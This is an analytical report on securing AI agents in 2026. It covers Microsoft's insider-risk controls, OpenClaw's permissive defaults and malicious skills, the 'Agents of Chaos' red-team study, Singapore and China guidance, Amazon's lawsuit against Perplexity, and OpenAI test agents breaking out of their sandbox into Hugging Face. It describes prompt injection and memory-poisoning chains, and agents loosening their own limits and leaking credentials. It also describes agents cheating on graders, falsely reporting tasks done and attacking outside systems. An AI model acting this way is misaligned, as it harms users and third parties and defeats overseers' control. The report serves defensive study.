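In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive argued for limits of this kind in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He recommends treating every model like an employee who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. The controls on what a model can access should sit outside the model, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. When a system fails, those affected should be told promptly, and the industry should learn which controls failed. Nadella adds that companies using a model remain responsible for what it does, whatever assurances its provider gives.

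Nine days later, Microsoft announced tools based on this approach. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) explains how they work together. Microsoft's software looks for agents on employees' computers and recognises 60 types, including Claude Code and Codex. It can give each agent its own identity and a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the software can first restrict the agent to read-only access, then hold actions with serious consequences until a person approves them, and finally isolate or stop the agent.

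A related feature, Dynamic Permissions, gives an agent only the access it needs for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. The agent can never have more authority than the person it works for. Microsoft also offers a sandbox that is monitored from outside, so a compromised agent can't switch the monitoring off.

Guardian Agents are AI agents that investigate when another agent's score changes. They can recommend restrictions or impose them without waiting for a person. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that people keep control of the objectives and of consequential decisions. Fast automatic action makes sense when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. But Guardian Agents also bring back a problem Nadella warns about, where one opaque model monitors another. An attacker who can plant text in the evidence they examine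 might mislead them too, a weakness that the fixed limits on access don't have.

These tools suit an agent that goes wrong over many steps, such as one that starts looking for spare credentials. EchoLeak would have been harder to catch because Copilot stayed within the employee's authority and needed only one answer to leak the data. A risk score might have risen only after the leak. Limiting permissions to the task would have helped if the employee's question required few files, but less if it required searching the whole mailbox.

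Customers also need the right products to use the new controls. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents them as features of Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, and of Project Perception, Microsoft's security system. Collab365 notes that a customer's licence partly determines which controls in the June documentation it can use. The Secure by Design agencies wanted safer settings at no extra charge. A small firm with a basic licence also receives emails from strangers, and it is less likely to employ someone who could make up for the missing controls.

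## OpenClaw, and what China and Singapore ask of agent makers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that he began it as an experiment. It came out in November 2025, and the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The AI model it runs on usually comes from another company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw's users have to install updates themselves and decide how much access the agent gets, whereas Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once on its own servers.

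### What OpenClaw can reach by default

The core of OpenClaw's harness is the gateway, a program that connects the user's messaging apps to the model and the agent's tools. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the gateway responds to incoming messages and also starts the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist.

The agent has the same rights as the user account that installed it. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that the agent can therefore open any file the user can, including the keys and tokens OpenClaw stores. A sandbox would prevent this, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run without prompts. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers call this "intentional UX", a deliberate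 choice about the user's experience.

Yet OpenClaw's *Security* also describes the defaults as "conservative", which is true of who can contact the agent but not of what the agent can do.

| Question | Default |
|---|---|
| Who can connect to the gateway? | Only programs on the same machine, except in container images, which are more open |
| What happens when a stranger writes? | On most apps, OpenClaw replies with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender |
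| Who can use it in a group chat? | Groups on an allowlist, usually only by mentioning the agent |
| Which commands can it run? | Any that the owner's account can run, without approval |
| Which files can it open? | Any that the owner's account can open |
| Can it see other agents' conversations? | Yes, for all agents on the same gateway, unless it runs in a sandbox |

Pairing codes stop strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they don't prevent prompt injection through a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge this and advise users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. But a new user who accepts the defaults starts with almost the widest access available. Codex users get a similar setup only if they choose the "yolo" flag.

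Anyone who can message a shared agent can use its tools, so a colleague in a Slack channel could ask it for a file that only the agent's owner may open. The maintainers designed OpenClaw for one trusted person, or a team whose members trust each other, and tell anyone else to run separate gateways.

### Skills and plugins

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are files of instructions and code for particular tasks. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can submit them. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that a skill runs with access to the agent's tools and data. So a skill that downloads videos could also read tax returns or send messages in the user's name.

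The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February, according to IMDA. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Macs. Skills from honest authors can also endanger users. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that another company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials.

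In February, the maintainers began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that compares the skill with known malware and has a language model examine what its code does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans them all daily. The maintainers concede that this is "not a silver bullet", since a skill can contain a harmful instruction in ordinary English without any malicious code. The scanner also flags harmless skills. Of the more than 700 moderation issues ClawHub's team closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

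Scanning only determines whether a skill is admitted, and an approved skill can still use everything the agent can. Plugins, which add functions to OpenClaw itself, run inside the gateway, and the maintainers tell users to treat them as trusted code. Under least privilege, a video downloader would get access to only one folder and a few websites, so a harmful skill that the scanner missed could do much less damage.

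### Repairs and the definition of a flaw

Some of OpenClaw's early flaws were serious. SecurityWeek reported one that let an attacker who got a user to visit a malicious website steal the token that controls the gateway and take over the gateway. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

Another flaw let an agent loosen its own limits. OpenClaw had a list of settings that the agent could not change, but the maintainers did not add every sensitive new setting to it. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an agent under an attacker's influence could then permanently change settings for running commands or forwarding credentials. The maintainers replaced the list with a short allowlist of settings the agent may change, so the agent can't change a new setting unless they add it to the allowlist.

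Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 as genuine and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports labelled critical, they closed 95. Steinberger blames the invalid reports on researchers who want credit for finding a flaw in a famous project. Some of the examples do lack merit, such as the complaint that an agent can run commands when it is designed to do so.

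But the maintainers decide what counts as a flaw. They normally close a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. On a default installation, an email that makes the agent upload a private file may not need to get past any of these. The maintainers would then treat the attack as a known risk of the design, even though the user's file has been leaked. Their count of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how safe the default installation is.

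The maintainers have since worked on narrower controls. In a security roadmap on OpenClaw's blog, they describe a library that keeps plugins' file operations inside a chosen folder, and a tool that sends network traffic through a proxy, where the user can block addresses. Approval checks can now detect a deletion command hidden inside another command. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August with contributions from 933 people, handles secrets and isolates agents better than before, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026).

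These changes help people who configure OpenClaw carefully. The maintainers admit that neither the file library nor the proxy tool is a complete barrier, since a plugin that can run any shell command can get around both. A sandbox would contain more of what such a plugin can do, but users still have to turn it on.

### "Agents of Chaos"

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a live environment for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, where its owner and others could write to it. The agents had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

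The researchers impersonated owners, planted instructions in documents and tried to exhaust the machines' resources. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures, in which agents obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems or passed unsafe practices to one another. They also describe unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

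Too much access was a direct cause of some failures. An agent without a shell or administrator rights could not have carried out most of the destructive commands, and a cap on computing time would have stopped runaway loops. When agents obeyed strangers, narrower access would have limited the harm but not corrected the agents' mistake about whose orders to follow. Tighter permissions would not have helped when agents reported that a task was finished but the state of the system showed that it wasn't.

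A vendor that follows the advice to leave out dangerous tools, such as one for deleting email, may push an agent towards a cruder method if it still has a shell. In a dispute over confidential information, one agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client without reliably checking that the information was gone.

Steinberger objects that Shapira and colleagues disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and left out sandboxing, then presented the results as if ordinary users would get them. The objection is fair about administrator rights and about strangers, since OpenClaw isn't meant for people who don't trust each other. But a default installation also has no sandbox and runs commands without asking. In one respect, the agents in the study had less access than usual, because each was on a separate machine, away from anyone's personal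 files. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent on a personal computer could by default reach all the files and credentials stored there.

One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but the study can't show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues did not run a second group of agents with sandboxes or approval rules, so they could not measure how many failures these would have prevented. The study also reveals little about agents working alone for long periods, because scheduled tasks often failed to run and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

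### Responsibility for a volunteer project

When an OpenClaw agent causes harm, the person who installed it is the obvious one to blame, because they chose the model, connected the accounts and could have read the warnings. Burgess describes this downstream responsibility. IMDA adds the condition that accepting OpenClaw's risks should be an intentional decision, not the result of defaults the user overlooked. Someone who connects a mailbox has decided to accept the risk to the mailbox, but perhaps not the risk to passwords stored elsewhere on the disk.

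The maintainers can answer that they give the software away and that most of them have other jobs. They say on OpenClaw's security site that contributors "provide their best effort". Open-source licences commonly disclaim all warranties, and European Union product law treats non-commercial open-source software more leniently than products for sale. This leniency is reasonable, because a programmer who faced unlimited liability for free code would probably stop publishing it.

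But OpenClaw is no longer only a volunteer project. SecurityWeek reported that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenAI would support a new OpenClaw Foundation with money and technical help. The foundation has employees, Nvidia has lent engineers, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* lists a Red Hat engineer among the maintainers. Volunteers may lack the time to answer fifteen security reports a day. Turning on approval prompts by default takes far less time, and the main reason not to is that it would make the product less convenient. It seems reasonable to expect more of the maintainers on default settings than on how quickly they fix security flaws.

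The company that supplies the model usually has no control over these defaults. OpenAI does have influence over them, because it employs OpenClaw's creator and supports the project, but a court would probably want evidence that OpenAI made the decision in question.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a similar case. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent in an OpenClaw-style setup had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, and did not review the post. The operator had authorised blogging but not this attack, and no developer had chosen its target or wording.

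Yao suggests that courts examine the record of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In another of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The record would show that he had asked for access to the event but never approved a payment of that size. California law already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't divide the blame among developers, modifiers and users.

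This method depends on a record that survives intact. OpenClaw keeps transcripts on the user's disk, where an unsandboxed agent could alter them. IMDA notes that OpenClaw's logs go by default to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart. A vendor that wants courts to divide responsibility fairly would store the record where the agent can't change it.

### China's guidance on OpenClaw

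On 23 March 2026, China's State Council Information Office published an item on new OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, which IMDA lists among its references. Including cloud providers is important for software like this because a government can't easily supervise hundreds of contributors or inspect everyone's laptop, but it can deal with the companies that rent out machines for running OpenClaw. These companies can provide machines that contain no personal files and accept no outside connections. They have much less control once a customer connects a mailbox, because the customer's token then determines what the agent can read.

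Chinese companies also work on the software itself. Tencent added full-time maintainers for OpenClaw's security, stability and marketplace, and set up a direct channel for its security team and the project to share information about vulnerabilities. Tencent and other companies that had tried OpenClaw contributed to Singapore's case study.

### How Singapore limits access in advance

In Singapore, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers agents in general and offers guidance to organisations that deploy them, whether they build or buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework's launch in Davos on 22 January. The current version, 1.5, was published on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

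IMDA wants these organisations to set limits before an agent starts work. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An agent that can search any file for the cause of a fault but can't change anything has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. If an agent can edit files and browse the web but needs approval for each step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy. An organisation can therefore reduce risk by removing tools, prescribing the steps an agent must follow, or both.

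IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt, where possible. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department that answers for it. Its permissions should expire, and it should not be able to pass them on. People should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA concedes that many current systems can't do all this, because they grant fixed permissions to a single user and work poorly when an agent serves several people or starts other agents.

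The framework includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. Dayos sorted the requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the person asking confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
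| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

The scheme is sensible, but its first row needs more caution than Dayos gives it. Dayos treats password resets as harmless because it can reverse them. But an impostor who asks for a reset also confirms it and can copy the account's contents long before the next audit, and changing the password again won't undo that.

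IMDA's advice on OpenClaw applies the same principles. It advises users to run OpenClaw on a separate device, keep it away from financial transactions and sensitive data, and create several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything. A separate service should hold the real passwords and tokens. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and the service swaps in the real credential before forwarding the request, so the agent never has a credential to leak. The off switch, logs and network rules should also be outside the agent's control. IMDA recommends testing these limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden and checking that it can't.

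IMDA also explains why an organisation can't rely on spotting malicious instructions one at a time. An attacker might plant an instruction in the agent's memory to gather all financial data in one place when preparing reports, and later add another to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each sounds like ordinary office procedure, but the next time the agent writes a financial report, it follows both and sends the data outside the company. A network rule that blocks unknown destinations would stop the transfer even if nobody had noticed the instructions.

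The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) covers such attacks in more technical detail. Its *Securing Agentic AI* supplements 2024 guidelines on AI security. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that CSA released the final version on 17 June after a public consultation, and that its measures are voluntary. According to IMDA, CSA's draft explained "taint tracing", in which an organisation maps how untrusted data could move through an agent's workflow. For the planted notes, the organisation would trace the text from an incoming email into memory, from memory into a report, and from there to any tool that can send data out, and it could add a limit at each step.

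### Dividing the work of least privilege

The Singapore framework holds the organisation that deploys agents accountable for what they do. The organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build and test the agents, cybersecurity teams set the minimum protections, and users follow the rules and report problems.

IMDA relies on the organisation's bargaining power with outside suppliers. The contract should state who handles security and data protection, and the organisation should ask for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its actions. If the vendor can't provide these, the organisation should look for another product, build its own or give the agent less to do. A bank can make such demands, but a small company has much less influence, and an OpenClaw user may have no supplier contract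 to negotiate at all. But because OpenClaw is open source, organisations can change its code, which Copilot's customers could not do. Nvidia's NemoClaw, for example, is a more secure version that others can use.

Bengio and colleagues give suppliers more to do in the Singapore Consensus report on agents. The report puts least privilege first among ten principles and divides the work of applying it among agent developers, deployers and the cloud platforms that isolate agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the Consensus, including people from Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy.

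OpenClaw's maintainers do the developer's part by building approval checks and sandboxes, but they leave both turned off. The deployer is often one person at home who has no security team and may not know what rights the agent has. If OpenClaw runs on that person's own computer, there is no cloud platform to isolate it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Singapore's voluntary guidance and a free licence give OpenClaw's maintainers little incentive or accountability.

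## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent

A website's owner may want to limit an agent that acts on the site, even if the agent's maker and user do not. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI startup, because an agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, was shopping on Amazon. Customers had asked the agent to do this and it used their logins, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. The dispute is about whether a customer's permission is enough or a vendor must also keep its agent away from a site whose owner refuses it. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well. An appeals court overturned the judge's order in August on another ground, leaving that question open.

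### How Comet shops

Comet runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome, except that it has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Milan Smith's (2026) opinion for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser requests each page from Amazon, just as it would if the user were clicking. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly.

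Every browser sends websites a "user-agent string", a short piece of text that identifies the software. The string can also announce that an agent is active, but Perplexity decided not to include this because it would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon wanted the announcement for the same reason. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's.

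### A year of warnings

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024. At the time, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran. This made returns difficult because the purchases were not in the customers' own accounts. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents off Amazon until the two companies had settled on terms.

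Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which follows Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon raised the matter twice in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. In a letter of 31 October, Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and gave it until 3 November to comply. The parties still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string to get around the barrier.

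### Access without authorisation

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to combat hacking, and under a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. Since 1996 it has covered practically any computer connected to the internet. Violating it is a crime, and a victim that loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue.

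To apply the act to a shopping agent, a court has to decide who is accessing the site and whose authorisation that person or company needs. If the customer is accessing Amazon, Perplexity needs no authorisation under the act. If Perplexity is accessing Amazon, the court must decide whether the customer's consent is enough.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, and with its users' consent, it caused messages to go out to their friends on Facebook. The court held it liable for continuing after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon argued that Perplexity was in the same position, since it too had its users' consent and had received a letter telling it to stop.

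### The rulings

| Date | Court | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Granted Amazon a preliminary injunction | Suspended for seven days |
| By 17 March 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Paused the injunction during the appeal | The ban never took effect |
| 4 August 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Vacated the injunction | Comet may keep shopping; the case returns to the district court |
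| 10 September 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's further challenge | The August ruling stands |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order.

Judge Maxine Chesney, who at first called the case close, found that Amazon had met these conditions. She saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity accessed accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's staff had also spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, at a cost well above $5,000. She followed *Power Ventures*, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. She barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from creating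 or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents obtained and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, certify that it had complied.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the act to agents. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reported that one judge at the appeal hearing in June worried about "unintended consequences" of using a decades-old law in this way.

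In August the three appeals judges decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Smith noted that the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so he concluded that it is only a tool. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, access means entering a computer system or a part of one. In Smith's view the customer enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which do not by themselves amount to entry. *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter, because the court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only authorisation.

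The weakest step is the choice between customer and vendor. The customer sets the goal, but Perplexity's servers work out how to reach it, and Smith says little about why the customer's part should matter more. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which Perplexity had described as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. This understates what the Assistant does, because Safari doesn't choose the product.

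Smith's argument from the rule of lenity was better. Under that rule, judges interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and it applies in this civil case because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, the customers who asked it to shop might be its accomplices, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to make them criminals. Amazon's claim under California law failed too. California defines access more broadly, but its law also concerns the person who causes the access.

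Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the panel had disregarded Chesney's findings of fact and refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the court's denial of the request in September. None of these rulings is a final judgment, and Amazon can still try to prove its case with more evidence.

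### Security and commercial interest

Amazon has a real security concern. Kaba cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, including an attack called "CometJacking", in which a single click could make the agent steal data. He adds that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping data secure. If an attacker hijacks an agent that is logged in as a customer, its requests look to Amazon like valid requests from that customer. If Amazon knew that an agent was active, it could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order.

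But Amazon gave the court little evidence of this danger. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them.

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon also argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended actions. The case of the Australian gym supports this argument, because its booking system let one member's assistant remove another member from a waiting list, and only the gym could have protected the second member. But the gym could have done so by limiting what any member's account can do, without banning assistants.

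According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so customers who may browse and buy may choose software to do it for them. In a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), the company called Amazon's legal threats "bullying". It told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

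Parts of Amazon's own case support this suspicion. Kaba complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These may be good reasons not to use Comet, but the customer can weigh them. Amazon also launched its own agents in 2025, so it would gain from keeping out a rival's. Smith found the harm to Amazon's customer relationships too abstract to justify an injunction, and thought one would "impair consumer choice".

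The dispute also matters to other businesses and to researchers. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' association, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity, and Smith adopted that brief's description of how Comet works. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers, who also use automated tools to collect information from websites.

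A law could require agents to identify themselves but let site owners exclude them only for reasons such as security or fraud. Without such a law, an owner can exclude a rival's agent as soon as it identifies itself, so a vendor that discloses its agent may lose access to the largest shops.

### From hacking law to contract

Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, on 21 September, that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This accusation could reopen the question of access, because the panel limited its ruling to the evidence before it and did not decide whether a vendor with more control over its agent would itself be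 accessing the site.

Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, so Amazon could close the account of someone who shops through Comet. But the customer did not decide to hide the agent. To hold Perplexity liable on the contract claim, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity accepted the conditions itself or wrongly led customers to break them.

Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage but cannot see them, which is similar to what IMDA recommends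 for OpenClaw. Meta's statement addresses part of the security concern, but not the complaint that Muse does not identify itself.

Blocking works only while the site can recognise the agent. A site can also list unwelcome bots in a file called robots.txt, as Amazon has done with two of OpenAI's. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file is not legally binding, so bots can ignore it.

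### What a vendor has to do now

Chesney's injunction would have forced Perplexity to honour Amazon's refusal even when a customer wanted the agent to shop. After the August ruling, a vendor whose agent works like Comet probably does not violate the CFAA or California's computer crime law by hiding the agent or ignoring a refusal. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision potentially gives AI developers "a measure of protection". The panel considered two statutes and one product, and its decisions bind federal courts only in the western United States, so Rijo's claim in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that no statute lets retailers bar such agents is too broad.

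The protection also depends on where the agent runs. If a vendor runs the browser on its own servers, its computers contact the website directly, which looks much more like entry. "Buy with Pro", which used accounts run by the company, would have been harder to defend than Comet. *Power Ventures* is still good law, so such a vendor takes a serious risk if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter. This gives vendors a legal reason to run agents on customers' computers, where an agent without a sandbox may be able to read private files.

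A cautious vendor would send an accurate user-agent string, have the harness keep a list of sites that refuse agents, and tell the user why the agent has stopped. It would not release an update to evade a block. None of this is technically hard, and it would put the vendor in a better position if the contract claims succeed. But a shopping agent that stays away from Amazon is much less useful, so few vendors will do this voluntarily if their competitors don't.

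The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether a customer's consent would be enough if the vendor were the one accessing the site. Its reasoning also provides little guidance on agents that enter systems where no user has an account, as some agents did during tests in 2026. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. If a hijacked Assistant emptied a customer's gift card balance, the court's description of the Assistant as a tool would not help Perplexity much, because a company that makes a defective tool can be liable for the damage it causes.

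## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI developers test whether it could help someone carry out cyberattacks. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In 2026, agents taking such tests attacked real computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Most of these attacks were control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions it wasn't told to take. No customer had configured these agents or approved their actions. The developer determined what they could access, in several cases together with a testing company or government institute.

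### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them.

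Each agent worked in a sandbox with a shell and other programming tools but no direct internet connection. It installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores copies of software packages. OpenAI explains in its technical report that Artifactory could go online to fetch packages and that many agents shared one credential for it. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, some previously unknown, to make it send other requests to the internet for them, which made it another confused deputy. They also used it to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

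Once online, the agents looked for ExploitGym's solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the web and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator rights over part of the company's infrastructure. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used another person's account on a third service to store files.

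None of this improved the agents' scores. Most had already found the right flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion earlier that week that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which it detected and analysed largely with its own AI. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

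On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's alarms went off because agents were now attacking its research systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably the intruders. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

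The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new models. This is unlikely in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack five days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
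| 27 June | An alarm reported agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI did not detect the problem until 19 July |

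The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, and stopping one test would have been a small loss. The July repairs blocked the flaws OpenAI had found but left the agents connected to a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

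### METR's investigation

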